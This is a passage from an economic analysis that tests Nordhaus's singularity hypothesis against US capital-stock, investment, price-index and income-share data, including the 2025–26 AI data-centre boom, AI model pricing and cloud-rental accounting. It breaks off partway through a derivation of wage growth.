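In 2015 two of Nordhaus's tests were positive, those for capital's share of income and information capital's share of the whole capital stock. The AI boom has since pushed spending on computers, software and data centres to a record share of annual American business investment. Their share of the capital stock can still be small, because computers lose their value within a few years while buildings last for decades.

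### Investment, stock and services

Economists measure the importance of information capital in three ways. Its share of investment is the fraction of firms' capital spending in a year that goes to it. Its share of the capital stock is its fraction of the value of all the capital firms own. Its contribution to capital services is the amount it adds to the growth of capital input, with each asset weighted by the cost of using it for a year.

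Suppose the island's firms have long spent $2 million a year on computers and $18 million on buildings. Computers lose 25% of their value each year and buildings lose 6%, so this spending just replaces the value lost, and the firms own $8 million of computers and $300 million of buildings. They also need an 8% return on both, so a year's use costs 33% of a computer's value and 14% of a building's. The firms then triple their spending on computers to $6 million a year and keep it there.

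| Computers' part in the island's capital | Before | After one year | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of yearly investment | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of the capital stock | 2.6% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Share of the yearly cost of using capital | 5.9% | 8.6% | 15.9% |
| Contribution to growth in capital services | 0 | about 3 points | 0 |

The investment share jumps immediately, while the stock share rises by little more than one percentage point in the first year. In the long run the firms own $24 million of computers and spend the whole $6 million a year on replacements. The computers then add nothing to growth in capital services, although the island has three times as many as before. Computers contribute to growth year after year only if spending on them keeps rising.

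Of these measures, information capital's share of the cost of using capital is the closest to its share of income, which is what matters in Nordhaus's model. Nordhaus tested its share of the capital stock, which is easier to measure but gives too little weight to short-lived assets.

### Nordhaus's shares

His figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis and cover all private fixed assets at what it would cost to replace them.

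| Share of private fixed assets | Information processing equipment | Software | Research and development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 1990 | 4.5% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 8.0% |
| 2012 | 3.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 8.9% |

Information capital's share of the capital stock, including R&D, nearly tripled in 52 years, but most of the rise came before 1990. Without R&D, which some definitions of information capital leave out, the share barely changed over the two decades in which businesses went online, from 5.2% in 1990 to 5.3% in 2012, because software's share rose about as much as equipment's fell. Computers made up only 0.5% of the stock in 2012; the equipment category also includes telephone networks, medical instruments and photocopiers. Nordhaus counted the test as positive, and the data for the whole period support that, but the data for the second half support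 it only weakly.

Buildings, including houses, made up about 78% of private fixed assets in 2012. For information capital to reach 80% of the stock, its value would have to grow about 41-fold relative to everything else. Nordhaus extended the 1960–2012 trend and found that this would take more than a century. Based on the figures in the table, it would take about 115 years at that rate, or about 450 years at the 1990–2012 rate.

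The 80% threshold does not quite fit this test, because it is a share of income in Nordhaus's simulation and he applied it to a share of the stock. Computers cost so much to use that they would reach 80% of capital's income well before they reached 80% of its value. With the island's figures, 63% of the stock would be enough. That brings the date forward by only about a decade on the long trend, so his conclusion still holds.

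### Capital services up to 2024

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that capital input in US private nonfarm business, measured as the flow of services from capital, grew 2.7% in 2024. Intellectual property contributed 1.6 percentage points of that growth, split about evenly between software and R&D. Information processing equipment, which includes computer hardware, contributed 0.3 points, down from 0.5 in 2019. Its contribution shrank in both 2023 and 2024, the two years after ChatGPT's release.

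Together, equipment, software and R&D supplied about two thirds of the growth in capital input. With capital at roughly 40% of costs, they added about 0.7 percentage points to output growth. They made up only 9% of the capital stock in 2012, so their share of the stock understates their contribution to growth. That contribution comes from steady growth in software and R&D, with no sign of acceleration. Total capital input grew 4.7% a year in the 1990s, much faster than now.

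The first estimate of capital growth for 2025 is also 2.7%, even though AI spending rose steeply that year. That estimate probably misses part of the boom, because it groups all business equipment together and gives a dollar of servers the same weight as a dollar of lorries. The later, detailed calculation may show faster growth.

### The AI investment boom

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the spending on AI infrastructure. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) collected these companies' capital spending from company filings and compared it with the American economy. The last row of the table is a rough estimate of the resulting share of the capital stock. It uses Wachter and Wachter's starting stock and 25% annual depreciation rate, and assumes the value of all other capital grows 3% a year.

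| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms' capital spending | $155bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn | $1,090bn |
| Relative to GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Relative to private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |
| Relative to the private capital stock | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The boom is already large by historical standards. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. If the forecasts are right, the five firms' share of investment will rise almost sixfold in five years, but their share of the capital stock will only triple. The whole boom would add about two percentage points to a stock share like Nordhaus's. That is more than the share gained between 1990 and 2012, but very small compared with the 80% in his test.

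These ratios are approximate. The companies report worldwide spending, which includes data centres in other countries and things like Amazon's warehouses, but the totals leave out smaller builders such as xAI and CoreWeave, which spent about $40 billion in 2025. The 2026 column comes mostly from forecasts the companies published by May, and none of them had issued a formal forecast for 2027.

Official statistics show a similar boom over a wider range of assets. *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li 2026, San Francisco Fed) finds that information processing equipment, software and data-centre construction made up a third of all business investment in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since 1947. If these assets lose 25% of their value a year and other capital loses 7%, a permanent one-third share of investment would make them only about 12%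 of business capital. To reach 80%, they would have to make up about 93% of all investment.

### What the boom adds to GDP

Storm (2026) writes in *Russell's Teapot* that AI data centres drove half of America's economic growth in 2025. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate of about a fifth for the year to the fourth quarter. Such figures depend heavily on the treatment of imports. If the island buys $4 million of servers from abroad, its investment rises by $4 million, but so do its imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. The purchase adds to the island's capital without yet raising its output.

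In the third quarter of 2026, US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. On the first official estimates, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% and software investment at 9.6% (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). However, the United States imports much of its computing hardware. The economist Menzie Chinn compared the revised investment figures with imports of computers, parts and semiconductors, and found that the two had about equal and opposite effects on GDP growth (*Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, Econbrowser, 2026).

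By this accounting, AI equipment and software added almost nothing to growth in a quarter when spending on them rose sharply. The calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses American workers and materials. It also includes computers and software that have nothing to do with AI.

An imported server adds as much to the American capital stock as one made in Texas, and any effect on productivity comes once firms use it. A small contribution to GDP during construction is therefore not evidence against Nordhaus's hypothesis. The import figures, however, weaken the opposite argument, that fast growth in 2026 shows AI is already transforming production.

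### Buildings and dearer chips

Statisticians count a data centre's servers as computers, its network hardware as communications equipment and its building as a structure, which American construction statistics put under offices. Nordhaus's information share therefore excludes the building. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that the building and its power supply account for about a third of the cost of an AI campus, so the omission could be substantial.

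Recorded data-centre construction is surprisingly small, however. Kalyani and Li put data centres at 1% of private investment outside housing, which in 2025 would be less than $54 billion, while a third of the five firms' spending that year was $127 billion. Part of the gap must be construction abroad, and part is probably electrical and cooling machinery that statisticians record as equipment.

Higher prices have also lifted the dollar figures. In Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook pointed to signs that demand from AI was raising the prices of chips, high-tech equipment, software and construction labour. When Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast by $10 billion, or 8%, it mainly blamed "higher component pricing". If all five companies faced the same 8% increase, it would account for about $56 billion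 of their planned $755 billion. Without that increase, their spending would still have risen more than 80% in a year.

Higher chip prices also raise computers' share of the capital stock, because statisticians value old equipment at current prices. When memory becomes more expensive, the measured value of every server already in use rises. In Nordhaus's mechanism, by contrast, information capital's share rises because it gets cheaper. A share that rises because chips are scarce is a sign of strong demand, but it is weak evidence on whether cheap computing can replace labour.

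### What the spending implies about productivity

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, used the spending figures to infer what the companies expect. They argue that a profit-seeking firm builds data centres only if it expects them to earn back their cost, so very large spending implies that the firm expects a very large rise in productivity.

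Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

Y = z^(1−α) K^α

where z is the sector's productivity, K is its capital and α is one third. Firms add capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. For AI, Wachter and Wachter set these at 25% and 15% a year, so each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year.

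Under this rule, the capital a firm wants is proportional to productivity, z. If productivity doubles, the firm can double its capital and still earn the same return on the last dollar. The required return affects how much capital the firm wants, but not the percentage by which that amount grows when productivity rises. Wachter and Wachter can therefore estimate the productivity gain without knowing the exact return investors demand.

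They assume that spending in 2022, at $155 billion, just replaced worn-out equipment. With a quarter of the equipment wearing out each year, the initial stock was $155 billion / 0.25, or $620 billion. Productivity then jumps once, by a factor M, and firms expand their capital by the same factor. Total spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 is

620 × [0.25 + (M − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × M]

in billions of dollars. The terms in the brackets are the first year's replacements, the expansion itself and three years of replacements for the larger stock. Actual and forecast spending adds up to $2,452 billion, which gives M ≈ 2.69. In dollars, that is $155 billion for the first replacements, about $1,047 billion for expansion and about $1,250 billion for later replacements. More than half the money merely keeps the stock from shrinking.

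In the model, the AI sector produced an estimated share of about 3% of output before the boom. Multiplying the sector's output by roughly 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Added to GDP by 2030 | Average per year |
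|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | 2.8 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | 8.3 points |

Only the moderate scenario follows from the investment data. The 50% probabilities are assumed, because that figure expresses the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will happen. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, likewise treats the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and the other two as tail risks. Even the "singularity" scenario adds less than half of the 20% annual growth that Nordhaus uses as his threshold.

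Wachter and Wachter put the chance of another jump after 2030 at 4% a year, which would eventually make the economy grow about 7% a year. They infer this from the stock market. Shares in the S&P 500 paid dividends of only 1.06% of their price in May 2026. If investors require a return of 8% a year, they must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year. This is a fragile basis for a forecast, because prices might be too high. Companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, which raises dividends per share without growth in the economy.

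### How far to trust the estimate

Most of the spending behind the factor of 2.7 had not yet happened when the paper appeared in June 2026. Forecasts for 2026 and 2027 make up about three quarters of the total. If spending in 2027 stayed at the 2026 level, the same formula would give 2.4, and if it fell back to the 2025 level, about 2.0.

The timing of the spending, by contrast, suggests a larger increase in the stock. The formula assumes that firms expand at once and then spend three years replacing equipment, but actual spending is concentrated in the last two years, so less of the new equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027. Adding up the yearly figures gives a stock about 3.5 times its original size, which would imply a bigger productivity jump. With depreciation of 15% a year, which allows for long-lived buildings, the estimate falls to 2.2.

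The model adds the output of the two sectors together, which implicitly assumes that a dollar's worth of AI services can always replace a dollar's worth of anything else. If the two were poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, the same rise in AI output would add about 2% to GDP instead of 5%. AI services would become so cheap that the sector's revenue would fall, and the data centres would lose money. Companies that build them are therefore betting that cheap information can take the place of other things, the condition Nordhaus considered decisive. Their investment is some evidence that it can, but actual sales would be stronger evidence.

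Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that companies might overinvest because each hopes to win the whole market. When they treat each firm as if it expected to be the sole survivor, the productivity jump needed to justify its spending ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. The result therefore doesn't depend on adding up rival plans for the same customers, though every firm could still be too optimistic. The estimate could also be too low, because a firm with market power may hold back investment to keep prices high, and a firm that expects large profits would need a bigger jump than one that expects only to break even.

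### Whose optimism the figures measure

Kalyani and Li studied the link between expectations and investment directly. They searched the transcripts of American companies' quarterly calls with investors for sentences about AI. Their score was the number of positive words in those sentences minus the number of negative ones, divided by the length of the call. They labelled a firm "AI positive" if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average since 2012. Almost no firms met this standard in 2016, but nearly 25% did by the third quarter of 2025.

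In the first three quarters of 2025, capital spending by AI-positive firms grew about 25 percentage points faster than spending by other firms. Since early 2024, AI-positive firms have accounted for all the growth in capital spending by listed companies, while other firms' spending has fallen slightly. R&D spending followed the same pattern.

The largest 1% of firms supplied 10 of the 11 percentage points that firms optimistic about AI contributed to capital spending growth in 2025, and most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Smaller optimistic firms barely raised their investment, so optimism alone was not enough to make firms invest. Many of these smaller firms rent computing from the largest ones, which lets them use more AI without owning more capital.

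The study cannot show that optimism caused the spending, because a company that has just committed $100 billion to data centres has an incentive to speak well of AI to its investors. The results do show that the investment figures reflect only a few companies' decisions, so Wachter and Wachter's estimate of expected productivity is in effect an average of what five boards of directors expect, weighted by their budgets.

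### The case that it is a bubble

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, thinks those boards are wrong. In April 2026 he described four pressures that could end the boom: AI companies running short of cash, a price war with cheaper Chinese models, trouble among the private lenders that finance data centres, and higher energy costs and interest rates. His main argument, which doesn't depend on these pressures, is that AI will raise productivity too little to pay for the investment. AI saves some work but also creates new work, because people have to supervise the systems and correct their errors.

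This objection is serious because the amounts are large. Wachter and Wachter infer a capital stock of about $1.7 trillion. At 40 cents a year for each dollar of equipment, it has to earn roughly $670 billion a year before depreciation, up from about $250 billion in 2022. In early 2026, Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year, more than double the figure a year earlier. But the company was on course to spend about $175 billion on capital in 2026. Microsoft and Oracle together had more than $1.1 trillion of signed contracts, but much of this demand comes from AI developers such as OpenAI, and Storm doubts that they will ever earn enough to pay.

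His evidence about the technology is weaker. He cites a survey of 6,000 firms in which about 80% reported no measurable effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but that period covers older systems and the early stages of adoption. He also notes that the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance work. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Investment had not slowed by the third quarter either, although bubbles often continue long after people first predict they will end.

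Storm's argument about construction may be stronger. He reports that builders had started work on only about a third of the American data-centre capacity that companies had announced, and that they brought about four gigawatts into service in 2025. Shortages of grid connections and equipment could delay the boom even if demand for AI is strong, in which case the 2027 estimates would be too high.

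Wachter and Wachter accept that if the productivity gains do not arrive, the boom will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". They draw some comfort from American railways, whose network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Companies later abandoned most of it, but only after decades of use. The comparison is less reassuring for servers, which lose about two thirds of their value in four years if they depreciate at 25% a year. An early glut of AI hardware would therefore leave behind mainly buildings and power lines.

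Company accounts may understate this risk. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have all lengthened the period over which they write off servers, reducing their combined yearly expenses by more than $10 billion. In 2025 Amazon cut this period back from six years to five for some equipment, citing the pace of progress in AI.

A bubble would also be hard to detect in the capital statistics while it lasted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the cost of using an asset without observing how much each machine is used, so a new data centre with no customers would still count as growth in capital input. The waste would appear instead as slower growth in total factor productivity.

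## The price of computing and the capital-output ratio

When capital goods get cheaper, the same spending buys more of them. Nordhaus based two of his tests on this. If a singularity is approaching, capital goods should get cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate, which gives firms a growing reason to use machines instead of people. The real stock of capital should also rise faster and faster relative to output.

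The two tests are linked, because statisticians need a price index to turn the value of capital into a quantity. Nordhaus gives the relation in a footnote:

real capital-output ratio = (value of capital ÷ value of output) ÷ (price of capital ÷ price of output)

Suppose the island owns $300 million of capital and produces $100 million a year, a capital-output ratio of 3. If the quality-adjusted price of capital halves relative to the price of output, and firms invest enough to keep their capital worth three years' output, the real ratio doubles to 6. An error in measuring the price of capital changes the results of both tests.

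### Nordhaus's results

The figures are average annual changes for the United States.

| | 1960–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of all private fixed assets, relative to wages | −1.4% | −1.5% | −0.5% |
| Capital-output ratio, all private fixed assets | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| Ratio for information processing equipment | 6.4% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Ratio for computers alone | – | 21.1% | 6.3% |
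| Ratio for software | 18.2% | 10.2% | 3.2% |
| Ratio for R&D | 2.5% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Capital goods did get cheaper relative to wages, but most slowly in the last period, when the hypothesis predicts the fastest fall. Better machines had little to do with the fall. Over the same periods, wages rose between 1.1% and 2.0% a year relative to the price of output, which more than accounts for it, while the price of capital goods rose about half a percentage point a year relative to output. Most of the capital stock is buildings, and construction has never had price falls like those in the chip industry.

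The overall capital-output ratio drifted down, so Nordhaus marked that test negative. Information capital grew relative to output, but excluding R&D, its growth slowed in each successive period. The 2021 article probably relies on the same figures, since the capital-stock spreadsheet in its published archive, *Data and Code for* (Nordhaus, 2021), dates from June 2014.

### Official computer prices have stopped falling

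The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a quality-adjusted price index for the computers that businesses buy. The index, *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, fell from about 814,000 in 1959 to 100 in 2017, an average of 14% a year. It then fell only slightly, to 97.8 in 2021, and was 103.7 in 2025, so computers of the same performance cost 6% more in 2025 than in 2021.

Computer prices have been rising faster. They rose 0.3% in 2024 and 1.6% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 they were 5.0% higher than a year before, according to BEA, and most of that increase came in that one quarter. BEA's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* shows that prices for information processing equipment as a whole rose 3.3% over the year to the end of 2025. Software has held the average down. BEA's price index for this equipment and software combined fell 0.4% over the year to the third quarter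 of 2025.

General inflation explains part of this. Consumer prices rose 2.6% in both 2024 and 2025 (BEA, 2026), so computers still got slightly cheaper relative to other things in those years. In the second quarter of 2026, the price of everything Americans bought rose at an annual rate of 5.8% (BEA, 2026). But inflation doesn't mean the test is met, because the test requires computers to get cheaper relative to wages at an increasing rate. With computer prices rising 5% a year, hourly pay would have to grow more than 20% a year for computers to get cheaper relative to wages as fast as they did, on average, between 1959 and 2017.

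Scarce chips and memory are one likely cause. Another is that statisticians may be missing improvements in the newest AI servers, which are hard to compare with the machines they replaced. The official index can't separate the two.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of capital services provides more recent data on the capital-output ratio. In private nonfarm business, capital input and output grew at about the same pace in 2024 and 2025, so the ratio barely changed, although the first estimate for 2025 may understate capital growth. In the 1990s this ratio rose about 0.7% a year, while Nordhaus's ratio fell 1.2% a year. His ratio gives computers much less weight because it includes houses and weights assets by value.

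Real business investment in computers alone was about 72% higher at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, based on the quarterly growth rates in BEA's *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment*. If a quarter of the stock wears out each year and investment in late 2024 was just enough to replace it, the stock grew about 11% during 2025, or 8% relative to output. If the stock had already been growing 5% a year, it grew about 15% relative to output. Both rates are above the 6.3% of 2000–2012 but below the 21.1% of the 1990s.

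### Should the ratio rise or fall?

In the growth model, Nordhaus and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab are describing different capital-output ratios. Nordhaus expected one to rise, while the Lab expects the other to fall eventually.

Subtracting output growth from the growth of effective capital (AK, the quantity of machines times their quality) gives the growth of the quality-adjusted ratio, AK/Y:

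(1 − α)[h + g(K) − n]

Here α is capital's share, h is the yearly improvement in quality and n is the growth of labour. This is positive as long as effective capital grows faster than labour and labour still earns something. The unadjusted ratio, K/Y, grows more slowly by exactly h:

(1 − α)[g(K) − n] − αh

As capital's share rises, weight shifts from the first term to the second. With an elasticity of substitution above one, output eventually becomes proportional to effective capital (Y = cAK). The adjusted ratio then levels off at a ceiling of 1/c, and the unadjusted ratio, 1/(cA), falls as fast as capital improves.

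The next table extends the earlier simulation in which capital improves 10% a year and starts with 40% of income. Both ratios start at 100.

| Years from start | Capital's share | Quality-adjusted ratio | Unadjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 47% | 220 | 81 |
| 20 | 55% | 480 | 65 |
| 30 | 64% | 1,040 | 52 |
| 40 | 74% | 2,110 | 39 |
| Limit | 100% | about 9,800 | 0 |

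With these numbers, the unadjusted ratio falls from the start. It could rise for a while if people built machines much faster, as the Stanford researchers suggest, but with a 40% capital share and constant labour, K would have to grow more than 6.7% a year.

The quality-adjusted ratio rises, as Nordhaus expected, but it doesn't accelerate. It grows close to 8% a year for three decades and then slows. His case for acceleration depends partly on information capital displacing other kinds and pulling up the average, which a model with one kind of capital leaves out.

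A bigger problem with his version of the test is that the quality-adjusted ratio also rises when no singularity is coming, even if the economy is stagnant. If the elasticity is one or lower, the unadjusted ratio settles at a constant in the long run, so the adjusted ratio keeps rising at the full 10% a year. Machines keep improving, but labour limits how fast output can grow. The unadjusted ratio is the better test, and a fall in it would be a sign of an approaching singularity.

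That ratio is also easier to measure, because it needs no price index. In the model, a unit of output makes one unit of K whatever the capital's quality, so K/Y corresponds to the value of capital divided by the value of output. Nordhaus's figures for prices, wages and real ratios imply, very roughly, that this ratio changed by between −5% and +20% over the 52 years to 2012, whereas in the simulation it falls by 61% in 40 years. By this test too, the economy up to 2012 was not on the path to a singularity.

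### What it costs to use AI

The official computer price index covers hardware, but firms that use AI mostly buy the output of a finished system. Bontadini, Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio tried to measure the price of that output in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft from April 2026.

The analysis starts from the user cost of capital, the rental price that productivity statisticians estimate. This is the required return, plus depreciation, plus the fall in the price of equivalent new capital, measured here relative to other goods. That relative price falls when other goods become more expensive, when the systems become more capable, and when sellers cut their posted prices.

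The draft's formula subtracts the price fall where it should add it. With a required return of 10%, depreciation of 25% and a price falling 38.5% a year, a dollar of AI capital costs 73.5 cents to use for a year. With the draft's sign, it would cost minus 3.5 cents, so an owner could break even while paying customers to use the machine. The error doesn't affect the price estimates. As long as the return, depreciation and rate of price decline stay constant, the rental price falls at the same rate as the purchase price, so Bontadini and colleagues can use what customers pay for AI services to track the cost of AI capital. This method also requires competition, since a provider with market power could keep its prices up while its costs fell.

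### A price index for AI models

Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. Bontadini and colleagues collected launch prices for 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026, and averaged each model's input and output prices. The series begins with OpenAI's GPT-4, at $45 per million tokens.

They gave full weight to 13 models they judged typical of the market and a quarter weight to six that launched at premium prices. They left out DeepSeek R1, a very cheap Chinese model, and GPT-5.2 Pro, a very expensive one. They then fitted a steady percentage trend to the other 19, first using posted prices and then using prices divided by each model's capability score.

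The last two rows of the table use the draft's data to repeat the exercise for the typical models alone, from GPT-4o in April 2024 onwards.

| Annual change | Posted price | Adjusted for capability |
|---|---|---|
| Draft's trend, 19 models | −24.5% | −38.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | −46% to +6% | −56% to −14% |
| Ten typical models since April 2024 | about +17% | about −3% |
| The same without GPT-5.4 Pro | about −3% | about −18% |

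The intervals are wide, and the one for posted prices includes the possibility that prices did not fall. The trend explains only 15% of the variation in posted prices and 35% in adjusted prices. Most of the drop came in the first 13 months, when the typical price fell from $45 to $10. Since then, frontier developers have mostly offered better models at similar prices, and the most recent models in the data cost more.

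The later trend is also sensitive to a single model. Bontadini and colleagues excluded GPT-5.2 Pro because it served a specialist market, but they counted GPT-5.4 Pro as typical, though it cost $21 per million tokens, about as much as GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023. Their adjusted price for March 2026 is about $8, but their underlying data give about $11 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

An index of frontier launch prices can also miss most of the fall in the cost of a given ability. DeepSeek R1 cost $1.37 per million tokens in January 2025 and scored higher than GPT-4. A firm that needed only GPT-4's abilities could switch and pay 97% less, a fall of about 84% a year since GPT-4's launch. Bontadini and colleagues excluded R1 because they saw its price as a newcomer's attempt to win customers. That is reasonable for a trend in incumbents' prices, but customers could still buy R1, and their cost is what matters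 for replacing labour. Models that reason at length before answering create a bias in the other direction. They use more tokens for the same job, so the price of a token can fall while the price of the job does not. For AI agents, Bontadini and colleagues suggest an index based on the cost of a completed task, which would correct this second bias.

### Dividing a price by a capability score

The quality adjustment uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI builds the index with a statistical method from educational testing, which can compare models even when they were tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores about 130 on the index, and GPT-5 scores 150.

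Like temperatures in Celsius, these scores have no natural zero, so dividing prices by them gives a result that depends on where the zero was arbitrarily set. GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the ranking and the gaps between models unchanged, but GPT-5's lead would become 67%.

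The published scale also can't produce the draft's result. Measured capability would have to grow by a factor of about 1.86 in three years to turn a 24.5% annual fall into a 38.5% one. According to the draft, scores at the frontier rose 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Applying those rates to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score puts GPT-4 at about 118 and the March 2026 frontier at about 156, which is growth by a factor of 1.32. The draft's data must use some other scaling, because they imply that GPT-5 was 30% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the published scale implies 15%.

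The adjusted price falls about 31% a year on the published scale, instead of 38.5%. Subtracting 100 from every score in the same data gives a fall of about 48%. Haskel (2026), in a short summary of the work on his website, puts the quality-adjusted fall at 30%, close to the 31% from the published scale.

A better method would track the lowest price at which a customer can buy a fixed level of performance. It needs only the ranking of models, so the choice of zero point doesn't matter. It would probably show a much faster fall in price, as the R1 example does.

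Even a very fast fall in AI prices would have had little effect on national statistics so far. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI software and services earned $72 billion worldwide in 2025, about 6% of the software market. If Americans had bought all of it for final use, and official figures had left out a 38.5% price fall, those figures would understate real GDP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points.

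### Rented AI and unrecorded capital

Most firms rent AI through the cloud, so they don't own the machines it runs on. National accounts record capital under its owner and treat a pay-per-use subscription as a running cost, like electricity.

Suppose an insurer on the island earns $10 million a year, pays $6 million in wages and buys nothing from other firms. It uses AI equipment that would cost $1 million a year to own or to rent from a cloud provider. For simplicity, the provider has no staff.

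| | Insurer owns the AI | Insurer rents the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's value added (sales minus purchases) | $10m | $9m |
| Insurer's wages | $6m | $6m |
| Insurer's capital income | $4m | $3m |
| Labour's share at the insurer | 60% | 67% |
| Cloud provider's capital income | 0 | $1m |
| Labour's share, both firms together | 60% | 60% |

The insurer works the same way in both cases. But when it rents, its industry seems to use no AI capital and to pay more of its income to workers, while the cloud industry looks extremely capital-intensive. Someone looking for the spread of AI outside the technology industry would miss this case.

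Total capital income in America is the same whether firms own their computers or rent them from an American cloud provider, so cloud computing doesn't hide a rise in capital's share of American income. It does hide the rise in a country that rents from abroad, because the capital income is counted in the provider's country. An island that rented all its AI from America would show a labour share of 67% even as machines took over its office work.

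Bontadini and colleagues argue that renting also makes productivity growth look too low in the industries that use AI. Subtracting cloud bills lowers those industries' measured output, but leaving out the rented machines lowers their measured capital, which raises measured productivity. They expect the first effect to be larger while cloud use is growing quickly. In the example, the two effects nearly cancel if the insurer doubles its AI use and its sales rise by the same $1 million, so measured total factor productivity hardly changes whether it owns or rents the machines.

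The national total omits some capital. When a firm rents computing power to build something that lasts, such as a model trained on its own records, the spending is investment, but accountants often record it as a running cost. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts partly corrects this. It treats long contracts for dedicated cloud hardware as purchases by the user when the user bears the risk, and it counts software licences of a year or more as assets. Ordinary pay-per-use access remains a running cost.

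Using American data up to 2024, Bontadini and colleagues find that the share of income going to software and related R&D has risen sharply since 2017, mostly within the industries that produce software. In other industries, the share going to digital capital rose only modestly. When they counted those industries' cloud payments as capital income, that share was noticeably higher. The adjustment includes cloud services unrelated to AI, so it shows that rented computing has spread widely but not how much of it is used for AI.

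### What cheaper computing did to income shares

Bontadini and colleagues also estimated how much more digital capital firms use when it gets cheaper. Their data cover nine industries in 12 countries, and they compared averages for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. They left out the software industry because it may behave differently from its customers.

With only two inputs, the estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.54 between capital and labour, 0.39 between software and all other inputs, and 0.82 when software is grouped with computers and communications equipment. A second set of estimates separates labour and four kinds of capital. It uses the Morishima elasticity, which measures how the ratio of two inputs responds to the price of one of them while firms adjust all the others. If the value is below one, an input that gets cheaper loses income share relative to the other. All of these estimates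 are below one, ranging from 0.38 to 0.89. The value for labour relative to digital capital is 0.59 when the price of digital capital changes, so a 10% fall in that price cuts digital capital's income share by about 4% relative to labour's.

This conflicts with Nordhaus's figures for information capital. He divided the change in each asset's share of the capital stock by the change in its relative price, and found an elasticity of 1.57 for information processing equipment between 1929 and 2015. After 2000 his figure for computers dropped to 0.60, while his figure for software stayed at 1.25. He attributes the whole change in share to price. Bontadini and colleagues allow shares to change for other reasons, such as technology that favours software at any price, which may be why their software figure is so much lower. Both sets of estimates indicate that falling prices have not raised computers'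 share since 2000.

Bontadini and colleagues also projected shares 40 years ahead. If digital capital gets 10% cheaper every year, its share of costs falls from about 4% now to zero within 30 years, and labour's share rises. The elasticities determine the direction of these changes, but digital capital's share reaches zero because of the equation they chose, in which a given percentage fall in price always lowers the share by the same number of percentage points. If the elasticity were instead held at 0.59, the ratio of digital capital's share to labour's would fall by about 70% over 30 years.

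The result fits Jones and Tonetti's weak-links argument, but the data end in 2019, before firms could buy software that writes reports or code. By the draft's own argument, cloud accounting also lowers such estimates, because rented capital is not counted in the industries that use it. Bontadini and colleagues accept that if AI takes over tasks that needed human judgement, the elasticities could rise above one, and cheaper computing would then lower labour's share instead of raising it.

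## Wage growth

Wages can rise even as labor's share of income shrinks. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages eventually grow 200% a year, although almost all income goes to the owners of capital. In other models of rapid automation, wages collapse.

### Why wages can rise while labour's share falls

The average wage is labour's share of income multiplied by output per hour. Wage growth is therefore roughly productivity growth plus the percentage change in labour's share. If productivity rises 10% and labour's share falls 2%, from 50% to 49% of income, wages rise about 8%.

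In Nordhaus's model, productivity grows at capital's share times the growth of effective capital per worker:

g(Y/L) = α × g(AK/L)

The ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows at (σ − 1)/σ times g(AK/L). Labour's share falls α times as fast as that ratio rises, which works out as (σ − 1)/σ times productivity growth. Subtracting this loss from productivity growth leaves a simple rule:

g(wage) = g(Y/L) / σ

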